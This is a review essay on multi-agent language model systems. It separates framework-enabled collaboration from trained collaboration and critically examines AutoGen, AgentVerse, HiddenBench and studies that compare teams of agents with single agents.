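# Enabling and Cultivating Collaboration in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

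## The difference between enabling and cultivating collaboration

A multi-agent language model system is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that exchange messages to finish a task or reach a decision. Developers have two broad ways of making such a group work well together. They can enable collaboration by providing an orchestration framework, which is software that determines which agents exist, what each one receives, when each one speaks, and how their outputs combine. Or they can cultivate collaboration by working on the agent itself, so that it collaborates better in whatever software it later runs. In practice the two overlap, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

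*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows how an exchange can fail even when both agents report accurately. In its example, one agent can see which type of electrical connector a customer ordered, and another can see which type the warehouse delivered. Neither can tell alone whether the order is right, but they could if they told each other what they saw. Suppose instead that each agent shares only its estimate of the chance of a match. If there are two equally likely connector types, and the ordered type has no bearing on the delivered one, each agent will report 50 percent whatever it has seen. Both estimates are correct, but the agents cannot combine them in any way that shows whether the order is right.

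A framework can do a good deal about this by giving each agent a turn, delivering every message, and requiring messages to carry facts instead of estimates. When Chu and Shen ran 60 order-and-product cases of this kind, pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44. A fixed rule that forwarded the underlying specifications to a final model gave the right answer in all 60, without any agent having to choose what to send.

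But designers often cannot know in advance which facts will matter. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code, the other has a service manual with 16 or 64 entries, and messages have a tight length limit. When the agent with the manual had to write without knowing the code, the team got 74 of 100 cases right. When the framework gave the first turn to the agent with the code, so that it could ask, teams of Qwen3.5 models got all 100 right. The same turn order did not help Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. Its teams got 35 cases right with this turn order and 37 without it, and in 32 of 50 exchanges Gemma had the chance to ask but used its turn without passing on the code.

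A model can also receive the answer and fail to use it. With a manual of 1,024 entries compressed to fit into one message, the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when the experimenters let it reason at greater length. So even in a well-designed framework, the model still has to send the relevant fact, ask for the missing one and use the reply properly.

### Agents, prompts and weights

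An agent here is a language model run in a loop. It reads messages or observations, writes a message or takes an action, and then reads the result. Policy documents tend to define agents as more autonomous. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, limits the term to an AI that can plan towards goals and act "with little to no human oversight". The prompt is the text the model reads before it responds. It usually contains standing instructions, a description of the agent's role, the conversation so far and any notes the software has fetched from storage.

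Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a model's neural network (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training adjusts them. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a general model. Post-training then refines it, sometimes on worked examples and sometimes by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. At inference time, when the model is in use, the weights stay fixed, so anything the agent learns has to be stored in its prompt or in files that the software keeps for it.

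Little of this standard preparation concerns teamwork. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) observed at the start of 2025 that developers had not designed or trained language models to communicate with one another. Several research groups have since tried to do so.

### The distinction in *AIT Academy*

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish enabling collaboration from cultivating it in *AIT Academy*, a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a general curriculum for AI agents. The curriculum is structured around the Confucian Six Arts and covers technical reasoning, creative work, and social and ethical reasoning, with collaboration mostly under creative work. In reviewing earlier systems such as the orchestration frameworks AutoGen and AgentVerse, the researchers describe enabling collaboration as "providing a framework within which agents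 can collaborate". Cultivating it means training agents until they can really collaborate, "regardless of the framework they operate in".

The word "regardless" is the most demanding part of that definition, because it excludes an agent that cooperates well only in the software where it was trained. The distinction between enabling and cultivating is also not clear-cut. Li, Zhang and colleagues class the earlier method MAGRPO as enabling, although it trains agents to collaborate by reinforcement learning.

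They argue that cultivation requires three things that evaluation lacks. The first is a curriculum, which develops a broad range of abilities before trainers push any one of them to an extreme. The second is tracking over time, so that trainers can see which abilities lag from one session to the next. The third is a realistic training environment, which resembles the conditions in which the agent will eventually work. These are reasonable demands, but a training programme could meet all of them inside a single piece of software without anyone finding out whether the agent collaborates well anywhere else.

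In the best-documented experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a single agent running on GPT-5.2 plays attacker, defender and judge in turn, and a scheduler picks the weakest of twelve security skills for the next session. Between sessions, the software stores a skill profile, logs and worked examples that the agent can use later. Over 16 sessions, the average score rose from 80.9 to 96.9 out of 100. Without the stored memory it reached only 83.3, but that run lasted four sessions, so the comparison probably exaggerates memory's contribution. The model's weights never changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect it to restrict how deeply an agent can change.

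For collaboration itself, they built four applications, including an attack-and-defence game and a negotiation over resources, and arranged the skills involved into seven layers. Four of these layers describe one agent working alone, for example by switching roles or running on different models. They say that the measurement of growth in collaborative proficiency is still under development, but they also state that agents completing all four applications show proficiency at the first five layers. They report no scores or baseline, so readers cannot assess that claim.

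A third experiment comes closer to measuring a team result. Nine agents play a hidden-identity game in which "villagers" must complete tasks or expose two "heretics". The villagers' win rate rose from 68 to 75 percent when they received a procedure for using players' past behaviour to infer who was likely to be a heretic. The experimenters report no significance test for this result. More importantly, they supplied the procedure and could take it away, which by their own definition looks more like enabling than cultivating.

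The proposal therefore offers a useful definition but no evidence that its own method produces the ability it defines. Cultivation does not have to involve new weights. An agent could in principle carry a file of notes into a different framework, and if it then collaborated better there, the definition would apply, but Li, Zhang and colleagues report no such trial.

### Where collaborative behaviour can reside

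When an agent does something helpful, such as volunteering a fact that no other agent has, the cause may lie in the orchestration code, in the prompt or stored memory, or in the weights. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) similarly divide an individual agent into prompt, memory and parameters (weights), and treat communication rules and the pattern of connections between agents as properties of the system. Tran and colleagues also separate the channels of collaboration from the agents, and count an agent's standing instructions as its memory. Those instructions often come from whoever built the framework, so assigning them to the agent is partly a convention.

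Sharing facts is one behaviour that can come from any of these places. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. In each, the facts given to every agent favour a wrong option, and the agents can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts. On 18 of these tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7 percent of the time after ordinary discussion. Accuracy rose to 92.6 percent when the experimenters' code attached all of each agent's information to its opening message, which disclosed the facts without making GPT-4.1 any more likely to share them itself.

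A prompt controls agents less, because they still have to act on it. In separate trials on three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 46.7 percent when told to share all information, compared with 20 to 24 percent under prompts that only urged cooperation. A single agent with all the facts scored 73.3 percent.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training a model's weights can change how it collaborates. It used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a setup where each speaker picks the next one and the reward depends only on the quality of the team's final decision. On validation problems, the share of runs in which every participant spoke rose from 61.7 to 86.7 percent. The turn-taking rules did not change, so the increase came from the model.

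These are differences of degree because behaviour can move from external software into a model's weights. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Harness-Zero*, with single agents rather than teams. A harness is the software around an agent that manages its tools, memory and control flow. They optimised a harness for each kind of task. A second agent, guided by that harness, then corrected a Qwen3.5-9B model's proposed steps as it worked, and they trained the model on the corrected record. Without the optimised harness, the model's average success on spreadsheet, app-use and chemistry tasks rose from 23.3 percent before training to 44.3 percent after. The untrained model with the harness achieved 41.7 percent.

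*AgentArk* (2026) attempts something similar with a group pattern, training one model on debates among several models so that it can criticise and revise its reasoning alone. *CoEvolve* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, updating a team's collaboration patterns together with the stored memories that support them. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) calls the boundary between adapting the software and adapting the model "porous", which seems right.

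Habits trained into a model's weights may help only in the software harness where the model learned them. Ye and colleagues cite a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues in which the choice of harness at evaluation affected performance more than the training method did. Training on feedback from several harnesses did not improve transfer to an unfamiliar, minimal one.

### A two-way test

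An experimenter can investigate the source of a collaborative result by varying the model and its setting separately. Changing the model within a fixed framework shows how much the result depends on the model. Testing the same model with a different framework, partner or task shows how well it still collaborates when its setting changes. Only a model that does well in these tests can plausibly be said to have a cultivated ability to collaborate.

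HiddenBench includes both comparisons for 2025-generation models. Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models in the same discussion format. Discussion raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy by 45 percentage points but did not improve GPT-5-Nano's. They then kept the model fixed at GPT-4.1 and changed the format. Each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason against the leading option, and later sum up the evidence before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80 percent. Anyone who saw only the higher figure might credit GPT-4.1 with a skill it had failed to show in open discussion.

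The effects of model and framework also depend on each other. When Li, Naito and Shirado prompted one agent in a team of four to dissent, GPT-4.1 teams improved from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, while Gemini-2.5-Flash teams fell from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. The effect of a framework can also depend on which models are teamed together. Park and colleagues found that teams of a single Qwen3 model did better when members spoke in sequence than when they all answered at once. When GPT-5.5 replaced only the final decision maker, answering at once worked better. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to the debate in psychology over whether the person or the situation explains behaviour. They argue that a model's prior training and its social context jointly shape group behaviour. If so, varying only one of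 them will mislead.

A trained habit can carry over to a new task with little of its benefit. In another TeamGym experiment, Park and colleagues trained a coordinator and its team on problems drawn from one collection of contracts, then tested them on 26 problems about mergers. The trained coordinator questioned every participant in all 26 problems, up from 20 before training, but the average score rose only from 5.12 to 5.58 percent. Counting only the questions would have made the training look successful.

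Findings about how much the harness, the software around a model, matters for single agents do not obviously apply to teams, because an agent working alone has no colleague with an undisclosed fact. In *PLE* (2026), an engineering exam for agents using late-2026 models, scores differed by 50 points across models, while changing the harness around a given model typically moved its score by about 3 points. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tested similarly recent models in 66 pairings of model and harness, found that both the ranking of the models and the best harness for each depended on the task, but it cannot isolate a cause because it used one run per task and unevenly matched settings. Newer models may well need less help from a discussion format than GPT-4.1 did, but testing this would require a rerun with teams.

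Comparing models inside one framework also requires a solo baseline, the score of one agent that has the whole task and all the team's information, because a model that reasons better tends to raise a team's score even if it is no better as a partner. Park and colleagues compared solo and team performance for eight models on problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software material. Splitting the necessary facts among several agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent.

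## How AutoGen and AgentVerse make agents interact

Working out how much of a team's score comes from teamwork requires knowing what the software does between messages. AutoGen and AgentVerse, both from 2023, divide the work between code and model differently. AutoGen is a toolkit that lets developers build their own conversation patterns, while AgentVerse puts every task through the same four-stage loop.

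### Agents that reply automatically

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework built around the "conversable agent", which has a role, sends and receives messages, and keeps those messages as context for its next reply. Developers can build an agent from a language model, a person, a tool such as a program that runs code, or a mixture of these. AutoGen therefore uses "agent" more broadly than usual, since an agent may contain no language model.

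Two ready-made agents cover many simple uses. The assistant is a language model with standing instructions to solve problems by writing code. The user proxy stands in for the human user. It can ask a person for input and run the assistant's code.

AutoGen keeps agents in conversation through a mechanism called auto-reply. When an agent receives a message, its software runs a function that generates a reply and sends it back, and the other agent's software does the same until a stopping condition is met. No central module directs the exchange. Developers shape the conversation by choosing the reply functions. The built-in ones query a model, run code or ask a person, and developers can add others, such as one that consults a third agent before answering.

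AutoGen controls the conversation partly through code and partly through instructions in plain English. The code sets the maximum number of automatic replies, when the chat ends and when to ask a person for input. The assistant's standing instructions are to repair code that fails and to write a closing word when the task is done. Wu and colleagues warn that models do not follow such instructions perfectly, so the system needs other ways to handle faults.

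### One task, message by message

An AutoGen demonstration notebook records a complete exchange from April 2024, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the assistant. The developer had set the user proxy never to ask a human for input, to send at most ten automatic replies in a row, and to stop when a message ended with "TERMINATE".

The user proxy first passed on the task of giving today's date and comparing how far Meta's and Tesla's shares had risen since the start of the year. The assistant replied with two blocks of Python code, one to print the date and one to download the prices and calculate the gains. The proxy detected the code, ran it and returned the output. The date printed correctly, but the price calculation failed because it used a variable defined only in the other block.

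The assistant sent a corrected version. The proxy ran it and returned a different error, because the data service had no prices under "FB", Facebook's old ticker symbol. The assistant changed the symbol to "META" and ended the data a day earlier in case the current day's prices were not out yet. The new code worked, and the proxy reported a gain of 50.11 percent for Meta and a loss of 30.86 percent for Tesla. In the eighth and last message, the assistant put these figures into a short answer and added the closing word, which stopped the chat.

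Only one of the two participants was a language model. The other, the proxy, was code that looked for a program, ran it and forwarded the output. This conversation between agents was effectively one model using a code interpreter.

The same applies to AutoGen's main mathematics result. Wu and colleagues found that the assistant and proxy together solved 69.48 percent of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of difficult school mathematics problems, compared with 55.18 percent for GPT-4 alone. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did better when it could run code and see the result, but no evidence that two models reason better than one.

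A person can join the same pair of agents. If the developer sets human input to "always", the proxy asks the user before each reply and runs the code only if the user enters nothing. Wu and colleagues tried this on a geometry problem that none of the systems they compared could solve unaided in three attempts. With a fixed series of human hints, AutoGen solved it in all three trials, and ChatGPT with its code interpreter solved it in two. They advise developers to start with a human always involved and to automate only after small tests succeed. In another design, the assistant can call in a human expert when it cannot satisfy the student it is helping.

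### Choosing the next speaker

Replying to the sender works for two agents, but a larger group needs a rule for who speaks next. AutoGen's group chat manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's response and broadcasts it to the other agents. The manager prompts a language model to select the speaker, so the wording of that prompt becomes part of the framework.

Wu and colleagues tested two wordings of the prompt for choosing the next speaker on 12 hand-written tasks, using a group made up of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. One prompt listed the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task, while the other presented the choice as role play. The group completed more tasks than an ordinary assistant and proxy under the role-play prompt, but fewer under the task-based one. With GPT-4, the group completed 11 tasks under the role-play prompt and 8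 under the task-based one, while the pair completed 9. With GPT-3.5, the corresponding counts were 9, 7 and 8.

Twelve tasks are too few to rank these designs confidently. The groups had a clearer advantage in ending the conversation properly, which they always did, while the pair failed to do so on 3 tasks with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues also credit the role-play prompt with fewer model calls, but this is true only in comparison with the pair. With GPT-4, the role-play prompt averaged 4.5 calls per task, compared with 6.8 for the pair and 4 for the task-based prompt.

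Two other AutoGen experiments added an agent to an existing design. In one, a model wrote code to answer questions about a supply chain, and a separate "safeguard" agent checked whether the code was safe. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the two agents detected unsafe code better than a single agent that did both jobs. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 8 percent higher with GPT-4 and 35 percent higher with GPT-3.5. This experiment comes fairly close to testing the effect of dividing the work, which helped the stronger model, GPT-4, much less.

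The other experiment used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. A third agent raised GPT-3.5's average success rate from 54 to 69 percent by supplying common-sense rules, such as the need to pick up an object before examining it. The agent supplied these rules at the start and whenever the assistant repeated an action three times. The researchers had chosen the rules by studying failed attempts, so much of the agent's help came from their own knowledge of the task.

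### AutoGen in late 2026

AutoGen no longer receives new features. Microsoft introduced its replacement, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches. The code repository for Microsoft's *AutoGen* now describes the software as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate.

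The new framework keeps group chat, along with patterns in which agents work in sequence, work in parallel or hand tasks to one another. The underlying design has changed more. According to Microsoft's migration guide, developers now build a graph of steps, in which data travels along the connections and each step starts when its inputs are ready. In the 2023 design, the agents' replies determined the course of a two-agent chat.

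Development continues, with much attention to reliability. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) describes an extension that saves an agent's progress so the agent can recover after a restart. In one example, a support agent opens a ticket just before the application times out. The chat history shows what the user asked for but not whether the agent finished the job, so a retry might open a second ticket. The extension therefore stores proof of completed work separately from the conversation.

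### AgentVerse's loop

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) modelled AgentVerse on the way human groups solve problems. The framework recruits experts, has them reach a decision, carries it out and evaluates the result. If the result falls short, the process starts again with recruitment.

**Recruitment.** Given a goal *g*, a model prompted as a recruiter, *M*ᵣ, writes expert descriptions. Each description becomes the prompt for one agent, and these agents form the group ℳ = *M*ᵣ(*g*). A "software tester" and a "UI designer" are thus the same model with different instructions. Chen and colleagues, rather than the recruiter, set the group size at four for dialogue, writing and coding, two for mathematics, and two or three for tasks that need tools. They kept the mathematics group small because they had noticed that extra reviewers made more false criticisms, which led to wrong answers.

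In AgentVerse's horizontal structure, each agent *m*ᵢ contributes a decision *a*ᵢ, and a function *f* combines these into the group's decision, *A* = *f*({*a*ᵢ}). The function might summarise the contributions or take something like a vote. In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver, proposes an answer *a*∗₀ and the others review it. The solver revises it until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out, and after *k* revisions the group's decision is *A* = *a*∗ₖ. Chen and colleagues used the vertical structure for problems with a single answer and the horizontal one for tool tasks, where agents spoke in a fixed order and an extra agent then summarised who should do what.

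**Action.** The agents carry out the decision, which changes the state of their environment from *s*ₒₗ to *s*ₙ = *T*(*s*ₒₗ, *A*), where *T* describes the effect of an action. They might search the web or run a program. In the coding test with GPT-4, another agent wrote tests for the proposed code, and the framework ran them.

In the evaluation stage, a feedback function *R* compares the new state with the goal and returns written advice, *r* = *R*(*s*ₙ, *g*). In the experiments, another prompted model served as *R*, though a person could do so instead. If the goal is unmet, the advice goes back to the recruiter, which can change the experts.

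Chen and colleagues describe the whole process as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions used in much of reinforcement learning. But *R* returns words instead of a number, and nothing in the loop trains the model, so any improvement between rounds comes from what the framework adds to the prompts.

Those prompts also prescribe much of the cooperation. In the tool tasks, they tell agents that it is essential to coordinate, break the query into small sub-tasks and take one each, so agents that divide up the work are following instructions. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that agents have difficulty communicating in the decision stage, because a group discussion requires them to judge when to speak and to whom.

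### What the loop adds and what the group adds

Chen and colleagues compared three set-ups, using the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the chain-of-thought (CoT) set-up, one agent reasons step by step without AgentVerse. Solo keeps AgentVerse's recruitment, action and evaluation stages but has only one agent in the decision stage, while Group has several. The scores describe models that are now outdated, but the design of the comparison is still useful.

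| Task | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 Solo | GPT-3.5 Group | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 Solo | GPT-4 Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (HumanEval) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Writing with required concepts | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dialogue | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |

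The coding, mathematics and logic scores are percentages of correct answers. The writing score is the share of 20 required concepts that appear in a paragraph, and the dialogue score is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the agents' reply above a human one.

GPT-4's HumanEval score rises from 83.5 to 87.2 with one agent in the decision stage (the Solo column) and to 89.0 with a group. Teamwork therefore adds only 1.8 of the 5.5 points, or three of the benchmark's 164 problems.

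The pattern is clearer on the writing task, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 76.6 to 93.6 under Solo, then fell slightly to 92.3 under Group. The framework checked each paragraph for the required concepts and passed any missing ones to the evaluator. An agent that is told exactly what it left out gains little from other agents' feedback.

The loop was not always the main source of improvement. In dialogue, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from Solo and four points from Group. On logic puzzles, GPT-4 gained 4.5 points from the loop and another 2.5 from the discussion. Chen and colleagues overstate the results when they write that Solo and Group consistently outperformed the CoT agent. GPT-3.5's Solo score for dialogue was slightly below CoT's, and GPT-4's Group score in mathematics only equalled CoT's.

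Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on three general tasks, and Group scored lower than Solo on two of them, writing and mathematics. They found that an agent with the right answer would sometimes give it up after another agent's mistaken criticism, and they traced about 10 percent of the mathematics errors to this. They did not see this with GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored lower in mathematics with Group (95.2) than with Solo (96.0), but the difference is two problems out of 250, which could easily be chance.

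In Solo, one agent works alongside a recruiter, an evaluator and, in GPT-4's coding runs, a test writer, each of which is a model with its own instructions. If feedback from an evaluator counts as collaboration, some of the loop's benefit comes from collaboration. The gap between Solo and Group measures only the effect of adding more agents to the discussion. That gap may also partly reflect extra computation, because several agents write more than one does.

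Chen and colleagues attribute Group's lack of a clear lead on the general tasks to the narrowness of the benchmarks, and offer case studies as further evidence. In one, a group and a solo agent each wrote a calculator program. The group's version had coloured buttons, keyboard input and more detailed error messages. But it passed the display's contents straight to Python's `eval` function, which can execute arbitrary code, whereas the solo agent restricted what `eval` could do. A reader who cared most about security might well have preferred the solo version.

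### Nine tool tasks out of ten

AgentVerse tested a group of agents on ten tasks that each required at least two tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter. The group completed nine, while a single ReAct agent, which alternates between writing down its reasoning and calling a tool, completed three.

Besides having more agents than the ReAct system, the AgentVerse group had a planning discussion, a summary of each member's sub-task, and an evaluator that could send the work back for another round. In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent stopped early with part of the request unmet, a kind of mistake that an evaluator could catch as easily for one agent as for three.

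In one of the tasks, for example, the user asked about the 24-point game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The user wanted the rules, a program to solve the game, and some similar games. The ReAct agent left out the similar games. In the group's first round, the agent responsible for finding them overlooked them too, but the evaluation stage detected the omission and the group corrected it in the next round. Chen and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison for these tasks, a Solo run with the same tools and evaluator.

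They also graded the answers by hand, sometimes generously. In a comparison of three cars, the group said it could not find the price of the Tesla, yet the graders marked prices as complete. For a request about home improvement projects, the group's answer stated that step-by-step guides "have been provided" but contained none. The graders counted both answers among the nine successes.

### What the designer decides and what is left to the model

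A designer can change any of the following without touching the model's weights:

- which agents exist, how many there are, and whether a model, a person or a program is behind each one;
- the standing instructions, including any instruction to coordinate or divide the work;
- who receives each message, and whether agents speak in a fixed order or a model picks the next speaker;
- which tools the agents can use, and when the software asks a person for input;
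- what information the evaluator receives, such as test results or a list of missing items;
- the limits on replies and rounds, and the signal that ends the conversation.

The model still has to do the rest, and this is where training could make it a better collaborator:

- describe suitable experts, or pick a suitable next speaker, when the framework asks it to;
- split the task sensibly and carry out its own part;
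- decide which facts to put in a message and what to ask for;
- tell a sound criticism from a mistaken one;
- recognise when it needs help, and when the work is finished.

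## What interaction adds over a single agent, and how it fails

A fair comparison gives the team and the single agent the same model, information, tools and total computation, to separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of writing more. Researchers usually measure computation in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

### Three agents with three times the tokens

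Suppose a model gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right when it reasons for 1,000 tokens. Three copies each answer with 1,000 tokens, and the majority wins. The team is right when at least two copies are right. If the copies make their mistakes independently, its accuracy is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The team beats the single agent by 8.4 points, but it uses 3,000 tokens. A single agent that answered each question three times and took the majority answer would also score 78.4 percent. If the three copies had to share 1,000 tokens, and the shorter reasoning lowered each copy's accuracy to 60 percent, the same formula would give 64.8 percent, which is worse than one agent with the whole budget.

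Bigger teams tend to use more tokens. In the software-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, but the team's total kept rising as agents joined.

When a team of agents outperforms a single agent, the comparison needs matched compute budgets, because extra computation could explain the win. If the team uses more computation and still loses, the result is informative even without matched budgets, since a shortage of computation is unlikely to explain the loss.

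### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four team designs, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, three agents work separately and the software joins their outputs. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, which assigns work to three other agents and reviews it. Decentralised teams hold three rounds of debate, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct exchange between members. All designs had the same tools and task prompts.

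| Task set | One agent (% success) | Best team (% success) | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised | +57% to +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised | −35% to +9% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0, independent | −19% to +2% |
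| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid | −70% to −39% |

Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the teams look better than they are. The command-line and software-repair sets also had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there are weak evidence. Even so, the results for finance and crafting were clearly opposite.

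Records of individual runs suggest why. A single agent on a finance question searched news and company filings one after another and covered too little. A centralised team gave regulatory news, filings and effects on operations to different agents, and the orchestrator merged their findings. Crafting doesn't split up like this. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, the only necessary job.

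Kim and colleagues say they matched computation, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in their paper contradict this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, compared with 27 for a team of three debaters and 45 for the workers in a centralised team. Centralised teams succeeded about as often overall as single agents (46.3 against 46.6 percent) but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the finance gain may therefore come from extra computation. The crafting loss looks more reliable, since the teams did worse despite having more steps available.

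They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The table roughly fits this rule, except for office work. But the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The regression term for the rule has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but this rises to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, once the analysis allows for results on the same task set being related. Their formula also predicted that hybrid teams would do best at web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but another design did best each time. The best teams of these newer models still beat the single agent by 3 to 14 points, so teams remained useful for this task even with better models.

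Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more strictly. They gave a single agent and each team the same total budget of "thinking" tokens, which excludes the prompt and the final answer, and tested them on questions that required chaining several facts together. The five team designs included debate, specialised roles and a sequence of workers. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, for example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 38.3 percent of four-step questions right alone and between 30.3 and 33.2 percent in teams.

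They explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* = *g*(*C*) the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality then states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising or passing on the context cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal reader of *C* makes no more errors than an ideal reader of *M*.

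Real models, unlike ideal readers, lose track of facts in long or noisy text, and Tran and Kiela accept that a message that picks out the right facts may then work better than the original text. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. A finance team whose members run separate searches may bring in documents that the single agent never opened, so the two sets of results are compatible.

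Equal budgets are hard to enforce on closed models. When Tran and Kiela asked Gemini 2.5 for long reasoning in a single call, the visible reasoning stopped well short of the budget, while a team making several calls produced more. This may help explain why, at 500 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Pro got 60 percent of one question set right alone but 66 percent in a debate or a sequence.

In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) found a much more favourable average, a gain of 11.5 points across twelve ways of combining models. The benefits were most consistent in coding and smallest in question answering. But the methods combined different models, and some only chose which model should answer. The gain may come as much from having several models to choose from as from any conversation between them.

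### When no agent has all the facts

In these experiments, one agent could have been given all the material, so using a team was a choice. Sometimes no single agent can have all the facts, for instance when two companies' agents each hold private records. In such cases, it is useful to measure how much the division reduces performance.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, took 32 kinds of puzzle that most models could largely solve alone and split each one into two partial views, neither sufficient by itself. Two copies of a model received one view each. They exchanged messages until one announced a final answer or they reached 50 exchanges. With scores from 0 to 1, the collaboration tax of model *M* on task *T* is

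tax(*M*, *T*) = *s*ₛₒₗₒ(*M*, *T*) − *s*ₚₐᵢᵣ(*M*, *T*),

where the solo agent sees the whole puzzle and may revise its answer once. A further control gave one agent both partial views and left it to merge them. The average scores of the eleven models were as follows.

| Puzzle family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
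| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent merged the views easily. Between 80 and 86 percent of the loss appeared only when the views belonged to different agents. The pairs had many more chances to write than the solo agent, so a lack of computation probably didn't cause this loss.

Stronger models lost less by collaborating. The weakest lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.994 to 0.932. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the same model working alone. But GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored only 0.71 to 0.76, depending on which model sent the first message. These results come from generated puzzles and teams of two, and may not carry over to larger teams or ordinary office work.

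HiddenBench makes the problem harder because its agents don't know that their information differs. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes West City and East Town look better. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together reveal a fire on the tunnel route to East Town. North Hill is the right choice, but the agents can see why only if they pool these facts.

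Across 15 models, Li and colleagues found that teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Before discussion, agents with partial information were right 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. Discussion helped, but it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by dividing the facts among agents. Gemini-2.5-Pro's teams did best, at 67.1 percent, which was 31 points below the same model with all the facts.

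More discussion did not reliably help. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams reached 23.3 percent accuracy after 15 rounds but only 13.3 percent after 20. Discussion added 35 points for teams of three and less than one point for teams of seven, though the two sizes were tested on different tasks, and few of them. Human groups also struggled with the same three tasks, choosing correctly 38.5 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. That gap is about 22 points, compared with 50 points for GPT-4.1.

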